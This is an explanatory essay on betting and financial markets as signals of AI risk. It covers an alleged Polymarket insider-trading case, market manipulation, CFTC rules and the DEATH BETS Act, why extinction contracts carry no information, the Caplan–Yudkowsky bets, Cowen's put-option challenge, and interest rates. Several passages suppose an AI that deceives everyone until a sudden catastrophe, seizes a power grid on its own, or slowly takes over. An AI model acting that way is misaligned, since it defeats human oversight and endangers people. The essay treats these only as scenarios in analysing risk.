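The bets in this case were on which people would appear in Google's annual list of top searches, not on model releases, according to CBS News' *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*. The best-known bet was on the singer D4vd. Entrepreneur's *A Google Engineer Used Confidential Search Data to Win $1.2 Million* puts that stake at $381, at a price near zero, three hours after Spagnuolo had allegedly viewed the data. Most of the money must have gone into more likely outcomes, because a profit of $1.2 million on $2.75 million is about 44%, roughly what a trader earns if every contract costs 70 cents and wins.

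Google and the prosecutors describe access to the data differently. A Google spokesperson told CBS News that the tool was available to all employees. The complaint, quoted in Mint's *The Google engineer accused of risking it all*, says Google restricted the data to "only a limited number of employees". Both call the information confidential, but the defence could use the difference to question how closely Google guarded it.

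In the latest step reported, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court on 2 September 2026 to dismiss the charges. His defence is essentially that he was gambling (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). The CFTC's fraud rule covers futures and swaps, which are financial contracts that pay according to some outside event or price. If a Polymarket bet is merely a wager, the rule may not apply. Everything in the complaint remains an allegation.

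An earlier case may reach a verdict sooner. Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US soldier, allegedly turned about $33,000 into more than $400,000 by betting on a secret operation in Venezuela. He has pleaded not guilty, and This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* gives his trial date as 7 December 2026.

Employers have been slow to respond. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor asked more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and other businesses about their policies in early 2026. Few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI had recently banned bets based on confidential information. Google did not comment then, but it told CBS News in May that such bets were a serious breach of its policies.

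### Should insiders be allowed to trade?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to welcome informed traders. In 2025 he told Axios that his site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market". On this view, a prediction market exists to produce an accurate public probability, and excluding the best-informed people defeats that purpose. Outsiders who dislike the risk of trading against insiders can still read the price. The argument has some force for AI, since a few companies hold most of the evidence on how capable their systems are, and governments and the public would like to know sooner.

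Both exchanges now prohibit insider trading. Kalshi banned two people for it in February 2026, including a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. Polymarket said on X that it had itself flagged Spagnuolo's account.

One reason to ban insider trading is that outsiders lose money, but it can also harm people who never bet. An engineer with $20,000 in No contracts on a September release has a reason to delay the release. A safety tester with Yes contracts has a reason to finish testing quickly. Letting insiders trade also rewards secrecy, because they profit only if the news stays hidden until they have bought.

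In *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule on which contracts exchanges may list, the CFTC imagines a terrorism expert who discovers an assassination plot. The agency wants him to alert the authorities and not to trade on the information. The same reasoning applies to an employee who finds that a new AI model helps people build weapons. She could tell the company's board or a regulator which model is dangerous and how. If she bought contracts on an AI disaster instead, the price might rise, but it could not convey those details.

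The benefit of insider trades also depends on when they are made. If the 13 wallets belonged to insiders, the public gained at most 40 hours' notice of a web browser. In the Google case, Polymarket's users got a better estimate of which celebrities people had searched for. Neither benefit seems worth driving other traders away. Insider trades on whether an AI company will automate its own research next year could be far more informative, but the profits would be slower and riskier, because an employee would have to lock up her money for a year on an event her employer might never confirm.

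### Pushing the price

A manipulator trades to change what other people believe, and may accept losing money on the bets. An AI company seeking investors might want a high price on a bet that it will lead a ranking. A campaigner for stricter laws might want a high price on a bet that AI will cause a disaster, while an industry lobbyist might want a low one.

Manipulating the price is cheap in a thin market. In the order book shown earlier, a trader who spent $487 on 1,400 Yes contracts could raise the best offer to buy from 28 to 38 cents and the displayed probability from 29% to nearly 40%. If the true chance is only 20%, those contracts are worth $280 on average. A manipulator would therefore expect to lose $207 in exchange for a higher displayed probability, which a newspaper may quote.

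Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed betting on scientific disputes, argues that manipulators can make prices more accurate. They do so by attracting people who know better. Imagine a trader who could find out the true chance with $100 worth of research, and who would then buy 1,000 No contracts:

| | Cost of a No contract | Average value | Profit on 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the manipulation | 72 cents | 80 cents | $80 |
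| After the manipulation | 62 cents | 80 cents | $180 |

Before the manipulation, nobody does the research because it costs more than it earns. The manipulation makes it profitable, because the manipulator has to keep buying from traders who have done the research to hold the price at 38 cents, and his losses pay for their work.

Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory market in 2006. They gave some participants an incentive to distort the price, but prices were just as accurate as in markets without manipulators. The other participants allowed for the bias by changing the prices at which they were willing to trade. This is easier when they suspect which way someone is pushing the price, as they might when a company's fans bid up its contract.

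However, *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi, 2025) reports a field experiment in which the researchers placed bets that moved the price in 817 Manifold markets, choosing the direction at random. The effect faded over time but was still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of probabilities to compare with the price. Manifold uses play money, so its users had less to gain from correcting an error than traders on Kalshi or Polymarket would.

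The two experiments are compatible because the laboratory participants all watched one market, while many Manifold questions go unwatched for weeks. A manipulator would struggle to sustain a false price in a market on next week's leading AI model, since thousands of people can check the leaderboard. Contracts on AGI have fewer traders and nothing comparable to check.

Long contracts are even easier to manipulate. Correcting a price of 30 cents on a ten-year contract can be unprofitable because of the wait for payment, even for a trader who knows that the event has a 1% chance of happening. A manipulator could hold the price there, and Hanson's better-informed trader would not bet against them.

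Some people can change the event being bet on, as OpenAI's leaders can by announcing AGI. A leaderboard is harder to change because a cheat would need to organize many false votes. The CFTC makes a similar distinction in sport. It is comfortable with contracts on final scores, which depend on many players, but suspicious of contracts on a single decision by a referee. It has not applied this distinction to company announcements, though every registered exchange must avoid contracts that traders can readily manipulate.

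### US law in December 2026

The CFTC regulates event contracts as swaps or futures. Several states regard some of them as gambling, and more than a dozen have taken action against Kalshi. In recent weeks the CFTC and the Justice Department have sued Utah, Arkansas, Louisiana and other states to stop them, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). If the states win, they could restrict AI contracts too.

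Some insider trading is already illegal. CFTC Rule 180.1 prohibits trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. An OpenAI employee who bets on an unannounced launch probably breaks this rule. Jain's trades don't break it, because Jain studies public code and has no such duty to Google.

Employees who trade are hard to identify. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed that exchanges collect each customer's name, address, occupation and employer, and keep the records for at least five years after a contract ends, as the law firm Seward & Kissel explains in *CFTC publishes notice of proposed rulemaking for prediction markets*. An exchange could then compare the customers betting on GPT-6 with a list of OpenAI employees, but it would still miss an employee who tips off a friend.

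The CFTC adopted the final reporting rule on 23 November. The National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026) says the rule comes with a guidebook on information that identifies traders. The article does not list the items, so the employer requirement is certain only for the June version. The rule does not bind exchanges yet. Its first parts take effect 60 days after official publication, in late January 2027 at the earliest, and others not before 26 July 2027.

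A separate rule will govern which contracts exchanges may list. A 2010 law lets the CFTC block contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal activity if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The agency proposed new criteria in June and sent a final version to the White House in November (Jarvis, 2026, *CFTC's Prediction Market Plan Under White House Review*). The criteria have no legal force until the CFTC publishes the final version, which may differ from the proposal.

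Congress may go further. The Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act on 19 November, and the House has until 3 January 2027 to approve it. The version introduced in March (U.S. Senate, *DEATH BETS Act*, 2026) aimed to prohibit contracts "relating to war, death, and similar activities". It would replace the CFTC's discretion over listed kinds of contract with a ban, and add death to the list.

### Which AI catastrophes could people bet on?

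Under the June proposal, a contract involves war or terrorism if an act of war or terrorism decides who is paid, as in a contract on an attack on Taiwan. A contract on the price of oil does not count, even though a war would raise the price, because the payout depends on the price an exchange publishes.

Under the CFTC's proposal, a contract can involve assassination even if its wording is neutral. The CFTC's example is a contract on whether the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro is out of office by a certain date. Because an assassin could remove him, the contract involves assassination unless its terms list the other ways of leaving office and pay only on those. By the same logic, a contract on whether the head of an AI company will lose his job would need such a list.

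The table applies both sets of rules to invented contracts. The answers are interpretations of the proposal and of published descriptions of the bill, and neither text mentions AI catastrophes.

| Contract | CFTC's June proposal | DEATH BETS Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 | Allowed | Allowed |
| US unemployment passes 15% by 2030 | Allowed, as an economic indicator | Allowed |
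| Congress bans the training of larger AI models | Allowed, as legislation | Allowed |
| Online fraud rises by half in a year | Probably allowed, as a general crime rate | Allowed |
| A hostile state uses AI to black out New York for two days | Very likely blocked, as terrorism | Banned |
| A terrorist group releases a virus designed with AI | Very likely blocked | Banned |
| An AI accident kills 1,000 people | Unclear | Probably banned |
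| World population falls below 7 billion by 2040 | Probably blocked unless the terms exclude war and terrorism | Probably banned |

The last two answers about the bill depend on how it defines death. In March the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), who sponsored the bill, said the bill would cover contracts that involve death or "closely correlate with death". This Week in Gambling describes the version that passed as covering the deaths of individuals. A court might read "individuals" as named people, such as a head of state, in which case a contract on mass casualties could fall outside the ban.

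The actions of an AI system operating without human direction don't fit well into the CFTC's categories. The agency defines terrorism by coercion and a link to political or social groups, and war by military action or violence by organized groups. If software seizes control of a power grid on its own, that may be neither. It might not count as illegal activity either, because criminal laws are written for people and companies. The CFTC could still add such an event to its list as a "similar" activity.

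An exchange could try to satisfy the proposal by excluding war and terrorism from a contract on an AI catastrophe, but the price would then reflect only part of the risk. Suppose the total risk of a catastrophe is 5%, and in three cases out of five a government or terrorist group would use AI as a weapon. A contract that pays $1 only in the other cases is worth about 2 cents, and a reader who took that price for the total risk would underestimate it by more than half. Someone would also have to establish the cause before the contract could pay, possibly during a war.

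Some objectionable contracts could still trade under the proposal. Exchanges can list a contract by certifying that it is legal. The CFTC then has ten days to open a review and 90 days to finish it. It can ask the exchange to suspend trading but cannot force it to. A contract on an AI attack could therefore trade for about three months before the CFTC blocked it, and could remain listed if the agency did not decide in time.

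Both measures apply to exchanges registered with the CFTC. Van Dyke allegedly placed his bets on an unregistered platform, and the CFTC concedes that a ban may move trading to foreign sites with less supervision. Public pressure can still limit what such platforms offer. Earlier in 2026, Polymarket removed a market on the detonation of a nuclear weapon after people criticized it on social media.

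## Can anyone bet on human extinction?

A contract on human extinction would fail even where the law allowed it. A writer for Econlib (2010) picked out the silliest prediction on an online betting site, that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the earth within ten years, and noted that winning that bet wouldn't mean anything. For the same reason, the bet's price would carry no information.

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on human extinction by the end of 2035 and pays full interest on the money traders stake, so that waiting costs them nothing. A trader can hold a Yes contract, a No contract or a dollar in cash:

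| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes contract | $0 | $1 that nobody can spend |
| No contract | $1 | $0 |
| Cash | $1 | $1 that nobody can spend |

Measured by what she can buy, the Yes contract is worthless in both columns, while the No contract is exactly as good as cash. Buying No for 95 cents earns her 5 cents if humanity survives. If humanity goes extinct, she loses 95 cents that she could not have spent anyway.

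Her belief makes no difference. If she puts the chance of extinction at *q* and No costs *n*, the contract is worth 1 − *q* to her, and the cash she would give up for it is worth (1 − *q*) × *n*. She gains from buying No whenever:

1 − *q* > (1 − *q*) × *n*, which means *n* < 1

The *q* cancels out, so someone who thinks extinction has a 0.1% chance and someone who thinks it has a 90% chance would both buy No at any price below $1, and neither would buy Yes at any price. The Yes price therefore falls to the lowest price the exchange allows.

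If the market pays no interest on stakes, the wait for payment can make the price higher but no more informative. When money earns 4% a year elsewhere, nobody has a reason to buy No in a ten-year market until Yes costs more than 32.4 cents. That threshold depends on the trader's beliefs for an ordinary event, but it is the same for everyone for extinction. A few people who buy Yes for fun, or to make a point, could therefore hold its price at 20 cents for years.

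### Beliefs conditional on survival

Extinction also affects the prices of contracts on other subjects. The economists Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general rule before turning to their study of bond prices. In standard finance theory, the price of an asset is an average over possible futures of what the asset pays, *Y*, multiplied by the value today of an extra dollar in that future, *M*. When nobody is left to spend money, *M* is zero, so that future adds nothing to the price of anything. For two assets that pay on the same date:

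price of *Y* / price of *Y*′ = E[*MY* | *M* > 0] / E[*MY*′ | *M* > 0]

E stands for the average, and the condition *M* > 0 restricts it to futures in which money still has value. The ratio of the two prices depends only on what investors believe about those futures, because the probability that money becomes worthless lowers both prices by the same factor and cancels out.

Andrews and Farboodi point out that *M* could also be zero for a happy reason, if AI made goods so plentiful that everyone could have whatever they wanted. An event contract that pays interest is in effect priced relative to a safe bond, so the rule applies to it. Imagine a trader who is considering a contract on the arrival of AGI by 2035 and has these beliefs:

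| Future | Her probability | Does the contract pay? | Is money useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI | 60% | No | Yes |
| AGI in a recognizable economy | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| AGI, and everyone dies | 15% | Yes | No |
| AGI, and unlimited plenty | 15% | Yes | No |

She puts the chance of AGI at 40%. But money is useful in only 70% of her futures, and AGI arrives in 10 of those 70 percentage points. If a dollar is equally valuable in both of the futures where it has any use, the most she would pay is:

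10 / 70 = 0.14, or 14 cents

Now suppose she becomes more afraid and moves five percentage points from the recognizable economy to extinction. She still gives AGI a 40% chance, but she will now pay only 5 / 65, or about 8 cents. The people who expect the largest effects from AGI, good or bad, may therefore be the least willing to pay for a contract on it. This barely matters for contracts that settle within a month or two, since few people expect money to become worthless that soon.

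### What play money measures

Metaculus avoids the problem of worthless winnings but has a similar one with its scores. The Brier score normally rewards honesty because a forecaster who states *p* is punished when the event happens as well as when it doesn't. Nobody will read the scores after extinction. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* and cares about her record while she is alive to enjoy it can therefore drop that half of the formula, which leaves:

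(1 − *q*) × *p*²

This penalty is smallest when *p* is zero, whatever she believes. In every future where anyone is left to compare records, a forecaster who honestly answers 10% will have a slightly worse one than a colleague who answers 0%. In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, someone writing for Metaculus acknowledged that questions about extinction create biased incentives and said the site encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs. The resulting figure is essentially a survey answer. It may still be worth reading, but the scoring rule does not make it more reliable.

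Play-money contracts on sites like Manifold have an additional source of error, because users can sell before the end. A user who buys 1,000 Yes contracts at 4 cents and sells them at 7 after some alarming news makes 30 play dollars without extinction occurring. The price then mixes a forecast of alarm on the site with the beliefs of people who want to display their opinion and don't mind losing play money, and nobody can separate the two from the price alone.

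### Paying the believer first

Another reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what anyone could offer him after an AI apocalypse that would be as good as $50 today. Nothing would be, so a bet can appeal to someone who expects the apocalypse only if it pays him beforehand. The sceptic gives him money now, and he returns it with a bonus if the world survives.

In January 2017, Caplan (2017) announced such a bet. Bryan Caplan is an economist at George Mason University who considers the fear of AI fanciful. His opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Caplan, in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, gives the full terms:

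- Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before 1 January 2030.
- As long as biological humans are still running around on the surface of the earth, the world has not ended.
- Caplan also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under that person's control, although he could hardly collect.
- If Caplan dies, the money goes to his heirs. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, provided that the inheritance is worth more than $200.

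Doubling money in 13 years takes a yearly return of:

(200 / 100)^(1/13) − 1 = 0.055, or 5.5% after inflation

Caplan sees the bet mainly as a wager that real (after-inflation) interest rates will stay below 5.5%. This is correct if he would otherwise have saved the money. Extinction would wipe out his savings along with Yudkowsky's debt, so his estimate of its probability doesn't affect whether he should take the bet, just as it didn't for the buyer of a No contract. He adds that he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. For the same reason, those broader terms would not have made the bet worse for him, so his willingness to accept them doesn't show how safe he thinks the world is.

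Yudkowsky's side depends on his beliefs, because he can spend the $100 before the world ends. Suppose a believer in his position values money now over money later at 2% a year, so that $100 today is as good to him as $129 in 2030. He expects to repay $200 with probability 1 − *q*. The bet is worth taking if:

(1 − *q*) × 200 < 129, which means *q* > 0.35

He gains only if he puts the chance of the end at more than about 35%. But the threshold is very sensitive to the 2%:

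| Yearly rate at which he values money now over money in 2030 | Chance of the end above which he gains |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

A bettor who accepts these terms may put the chance of human extinction at 50% or at almost zero, and an outsider can't tell which without knowing how impatient or short of cash the bettor is.

In 2026 Caplan found a second taker. According to Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, he paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500 after inflation if the world has not ended by the same date. Caplan argues that believers should like these terms even better than the old ones, because AI has advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected. The numbers show why few of them would:

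| | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Colburn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repay double | 13 years | Under 4 years |
| Implied interest after inflation | 5.5% a year | At least 19% a year |
| Chance of the end needed to gain, at 2% | 35% | About 46% |
| The same chance as a constant yearly risk | 3.3% | About 14% |

A believer would have to think the yearly risk is about four times what it was in 2017 for the new bet to be as attractive as the old one. Someone who thinks AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone by 2030 is extremely worried by any normal standard, but should still turn down the new bet.

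### Loans and broken promises

A bet that pays the believer first depends on trust. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that he will not see his money in a surviving world, the $200 is worth $180 to him on average, and his expected return falls from 5.5% to 4.6%. The effect on the other side is larger. A believer who privately expects a 25% chance of being unable to pay, or of talking his way out of it, gains from the bet when:

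(1 − *q*) × 0.75 × 200 < 129, which means *q* > 0.14

So a bettor who is careless about debts can accept the same terms as an honest one who thinks extinction is more than twice as likely. Making the believer deposit the $200 in advance would fix this, but it would leave him with $100 less to spend before extinction instead of $100 more. Exchanges can't host such a bet because they require both sides to put up their money when they trade.

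Ordinary loans make it even harder to infer a probability from the bet. If a bank would lend the believer $100 for 13 years at 2% after inflation, he would owe it $129 if the world survived, compared with $200 to Caplan. Neither debt would matter if the world ended. The loan is therefore better for him however likely he thinks extinction is, and anyone who could get it should refuse the bet. At 8%, the bank would want $272, and the bet is a bargain even for a borrower who thinks AI is harmless. Few banks make long unsecured loans to people who want to spend the money, so accepting the bet may be better evidence about a person's access to credit than about his fears.

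Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously. That might follow for somebody who is nearly certain of extinction. But a person who puts the chance at 20% and spends everything has an 80% chance of growing old in debt. Saving somewhat less for retirement would fit that belief much better, and outsiders would hardly notice it.

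Neither man had much at stake in the 2017 bet, which was worth $100 and made as a joke. Its terms required Caplan to mention that Yudkowsky strongly prefers the world not to end and was trying to exploit Caplan's perfect record of winning bets. It would be a mistake to infer a probability of 35% from the bet.

### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, a colleague of Caplan's who co-writes Marginal Revolution, thinks believers don't need private bets because they can buy put options in the stock market. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price until a certain date. Say a share index stands at 100 and a trader pays $1 for the right to sell it at 70 within a year. If the index falls to 50, she can buy at 50 and sell at 70, for a profit of $19. If it stays above 70, she loses her dollar.

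In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on puts that pay only in a severe crash, and investing everything else as usual. He argues that most bad scenarios include moments of great alarm well before everyone dies, when the owner could cash in the puts. If no catastrophe comes, she can think of the cost as insurance she didn't need. He suspects that worriers don't do this because, deep down, they don't expect things to turn out so badly.

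Two years earlier, Cowen had attacked the usual excuses for not betting. Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024) lists ten that he had heard from effective altruists, members of a charitable movement in which many people worry about AI. They include not knowing when the end will come, not needing money afterwards, and having already made a lot of money on Nvidia shares. Cowen replies to the complaint that such bets are gambling by saying that they would be hedging for a person with these fears, but he doesn't refute the excuses one by one.

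Cowen's best argument is in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024). Several people at a conference had told him that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a powerful AI would deceive everyone until then. He answered that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, more evidence and discussion will not persuade more investors, so the worriers would be predicting that their own ideas will not spread. He asked why anyone should hold a view today that twenty more years of evidence will not make more convincing to others.

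Yudkowsky had answered a related argument about interest rates. A trader who foresees an event makes money when other investors come to agree with her, usually because the event has happened. After extinction nobody is left to agree, so she profits only if most investors accept that they are about to die while there is still time to spend the money. Professional traders have little reason to bet on that, because they lose their jobs if they are wrong and won't be alive to benefit if they are right. On this view, prices show that investors don't expect a general panic about AI in the next few years, but not whether that is because humanity will be safe or because it won't see the danger coming.

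Yudkowsky's own comparison with Covid helps show the limits of this reply. He notes that some people made large profits by betting early in 2020 that markets would become more volatile. These bets paid off because the pandemic soon became obvious to everyone and left nearly all investors alive.

Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, at first agreed with Cowen. He asked why a believer wouldn't at least keep buying long-dated puts, unless she expected an almost instantaneous catastrophe. He then changed his mind about that exception, concluding that if people can't distinguish the day before everyone dies from the day itself, no bet is available and Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz are right. He still thinks that people who expect visible trouble first can bet on it. They could pay a bank to design a product he calls an AI Collapse Linked Note, though it would be complicated and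 expensive.

Another objection is that most people who worry about AI risk expect share prices to rise. Cowen himself quotes the science writer Tom Chivers, whose central expectation is that AI will boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money if the economy boomed and be pointless if everyone died. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people in AI safety mostly give him optimistic investment advice, such as buying Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic for the shares. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that this might end in extinction, but the first belief matters more to an investor. He writes that the opposite of their view, in financial terms, is that AI is a bubble.

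Cowen answers that such investments are easy bets, since shares tend to earn a normal return even for people who are wrong about AI. The purchases therefore prove little, but this doesn't show that the worriers are making a mistake by owning the shares.

### Sudden extinction or a slow crisis

The dispute turns mostly on how much warning people would get, and an invented example shows how much. A worrier spends $7,500 a year on puts that pay $150,000 if shares crash that year. Crashes with ordinary causes have a 3% chance each year. An AI catastrophe adds to this only if investors notice it coming and shares fall before the end. Her average yearly gain or loss is then:

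| Her chance of AI catastrophe within ten years | No warning | Warning in half of cases | Warning in every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$3,000 | −$2,250 | −$1,500 |
| 20% | −$3,000 | −$1,500 | $0 |
| 50% | −$3,000 | +$750 | +$4,500 |

The middle figure assumes the 20% is spread evenly over ten years, which gives 2% a year. Half of that comes with a warning, so the total chance of a payout is 3% + 1% = 4%. She receives $6,000 on average and pays $7,500.

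If extinction is sudden, the puts lose money whatever the buyer believes, and someone who is certain of doom should not own any. Cowen's advice pays off on average only in the bottom row, for someone who thinks catastrophe is about 50% likely and expects a warning in a good share of cases. If the options were cheaper, it would pay off for more people. A worrier might also accept an average loss, as people do with fire insurance, because she would badly need the money in a crisis. The zeros and small losses in the table therefore don't rule out buying.

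Even with a warning, the puts would pay only if investors became frightened before the options expired, shares fell instead of rising on the profits of AI companies, and the exchange was still open to pay. A slow takeover in which AI companies earned record profits until the last month would frighten many people but leave the puts worthless.

I would not call the empty column a defence of sudden-extinction claims, however.

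A person can have sound reasons to expect a disaster that nobody else will see in advance. An engineer who finds a hidden crack in a dam may be right even if the people downstream don't believe her until the dam bursts, so Cowen is wrong to treat an argument's failure to persuade people as a sign that it is weak. Krishnan calls the prediction that nobody could detect the last day in advance unfalsifiable. Market prices can't test that prediction, so anyone who makes it has to support it with other evidence, as the engineer can by pointing to the crack.

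Failing to buy puts is therefore decent evidence that a person doesn't believe AI will probably cause a slow crisis that investors notice and that drives share prices down. Someone with savings who says she expects such a crisis should have an answer for Cowen if she hasn't bought puts. She could also look for contracts on early warning events, which would pay out while people are still alive.

### Disasters that leave survivors

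Bets on a disaster work much better if people survive to spend their winnings. Andrews and Farboodi distinguish extinction from the rare disasters that financial economists usually study, in which people become much poorer but assets continue to pay. The risk of such a disaster makes a safe future payment worth more today, because money would be more valuable than usual, whereas the risk of extinction makes that payment worth less.

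Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet of this sort. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad. He wins $5,000 if Caplan judges that at least one of several dramatic changes has occurred by the end of 2044. Neither man has to pay in advance, because both expect to be alive to settle the bet in most of the futures they disagree about.

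For contracts on an exchange, the price depends on how much people need the money and on whether they will get it. Let *m* be the value of a dollar in the disaster compared with normal times, and *k* the chance that the exchange pays. The most a buyer would offer for a Yes contract on a disaster with probability *q* is:

*qmk* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

With *q* at 5% and invented values for the rest, this gives:

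| Disaster | Value of a dollar (*m*) | Chance of payment (*k*) | Most a buyer would offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slump that barely affects traders | 1 | 100% | 5 cents |
| A depression | 2 | 100% | 10 cents |
| Mass deaths, but courts and banks still work | 4 | 90% | 16 cents |
| Mass deaths, and most institutions collapse | 4 | 10% | 2 cents |
| Extinction | 0 | 0% | 0 cents |

All five events are equally likely, but as severity increases, the price first rises to three times the probability and then falls to zero. A reader who read the last two prices as probabilities would conclude that the worst disasters are the least likely.

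The price can collapse well before the last human dies. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten said he would count the loss of 99.99% of humanity as an apocalypse, which would leave fewer than a million people alive. Under the terms of the 2017 bet, the world would not have ended, and Yudkowsky or his heir would owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

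## Do interest rates and share prices show what investors believe about AI?

A contract on extinction fails because its payout comes too late to spend. But someone who expects the world to end before 2056 can act on that belief now by saving less and spending more. If many people did this, long-term bond prices would fall, and anyone could see this without waiting for the catastrophe. Some economists therefore look at bond prices for evidence of what investors believe about AI.

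A bond is a loan that investors can resell. Its yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price and keeps it until it is repaid, so yields rise when prices fall. Richter (2026), in *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction*, puts the US government's tradable debt at $31.8 trillion. About $2.16 trillion of this is in Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), whose payments grow with consumer prices. The yield on TIPS is a real interest rate, the return after inflation.

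Banks and pension funds can lose billions by misjudging the next thirty years, so they have a strong reason to consider anything that might affect that period, including AI. By comparison, Polymarket's contract on an AGI announcement by OpenAI had drawn less than $80,000 by June 2026. But bond prices also depend on inflation, central banks and government borrowing, so somebody has to work out how much of a price movement comes from AI.

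### Why people who expect to be rich or dead save less

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies a standard theory of saving to transformative AI, meaning AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or on human survival. It considers two extremes, AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that kills everyone. The prospect of either should raise real interest rates.

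Take a woman who is deciding whether to lend $1 for a year. She may have three reasons to ask for more than $1 back:

- She is impatient, and values a dollar next year 1% less than a dollar now even if nothing else changes.
- She expects to be richer. If her spending grows by a fraction *g*, an extra dollar will matter less to her by about the same proportion, as on the logarithmic scale of the Kelly rule.
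- She may die. If the chance of this is *d*, she will be there to spend the dollar only with probability 1 − *d*.

The least she will accept is:

1.01 × (1 + *g*) / (1 − *d*)

| What she expects | Least she will accept for $1 | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% growth, no risk of death | $1.02 | 2% |
| 30% growth, no risk of death | $1.31 | 31% |
| 1% growth, 10% risk of death | $1.13 | 13% |

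If everyone thinks as she does, borrowers have to offer these rates because nobody will lend for less. A lender compares money in the future with money today, so the risk of extinction affects interest rates, though it could not affect the price of an extinction contract.

The general formula, with the risk of death written separately, is approximately:

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg* − ½*γ*²*V*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly risk of death and *g* is expected growth in spending. Risk aversion, *γ*, measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. In the example above, *γ* is 1. If *γ* is 2, doubling a person's spending cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter. *V* is the variance of growth, a measure of uncertainty, which lowers the rate because people save more when they are unsure of their future.

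The last term can cancel the effect of growth. Suppose news about AI raises expected growth from 1% to 2% and the standard deviation of growth from 2% to 10%. With risk aversion of 2, higher growth adds 2 percentage points to the interest rate and greater uncertainty subtracts 1.9.

### Does expected growth raise interest rates in practice?

Chow and colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates, using yields on inflation-linked bonds and professional forecasts for 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of growth over the next ten years by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, growth over the next 10 to 20 years also tended to be faster when real rates were higher.

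Expected growth and interest rates do seem to be linked, but changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in interest rates, depending on the comparison. Chow and colleagues also removed cases in which forecasters changed their estimate by more than half a point between surveys, because the interest rate data were unreliable at such times. Their evidence therefore comes from small changes in expectations, and a jump to 30% growth would be far larger than any of these.

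For evidence on how people respond to the risk of death, they rely on studies of individuals. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in the future when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that a whole country would do so because of a risk from AI.

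Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post in January 2023, when real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They thought this meant either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that investors were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Their later paper roughly estimates from their data that the ten-year US real rate at the end of 2022, which was 1.6%, would go with growth of 2.6% a year, far below 30%. Yudkowsky was responding to this kind of argument in his reply about interest rates.

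Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that there is more than one kind of economic growth. In one case that Chow and colleagues discuss, growth brings goods that do not exist today, such as a drug that adds twenty healthy years to life, so people may want money in 2050 as much as they want it now. Interest rates would then stay low even if investors expected very rapid growth, though they would still rise if investors expected extinction.

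### Real interest rates in 2026

Rates are no longer low. The yield on 30-year TIPS rose from −0.6% at the end of 2021 to 2.9% in July 2026. The German financial site Aktiencheck reported in *US-Anleihen* (2026) that this yield had reached 3.19% by 23 November, and that the ten-year yield was 2.78%, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier. On 19 November, the US Treasury sold ten-year TIPS at 2.903%, the highest yield at such an auction since July 2002, according to the same site's *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

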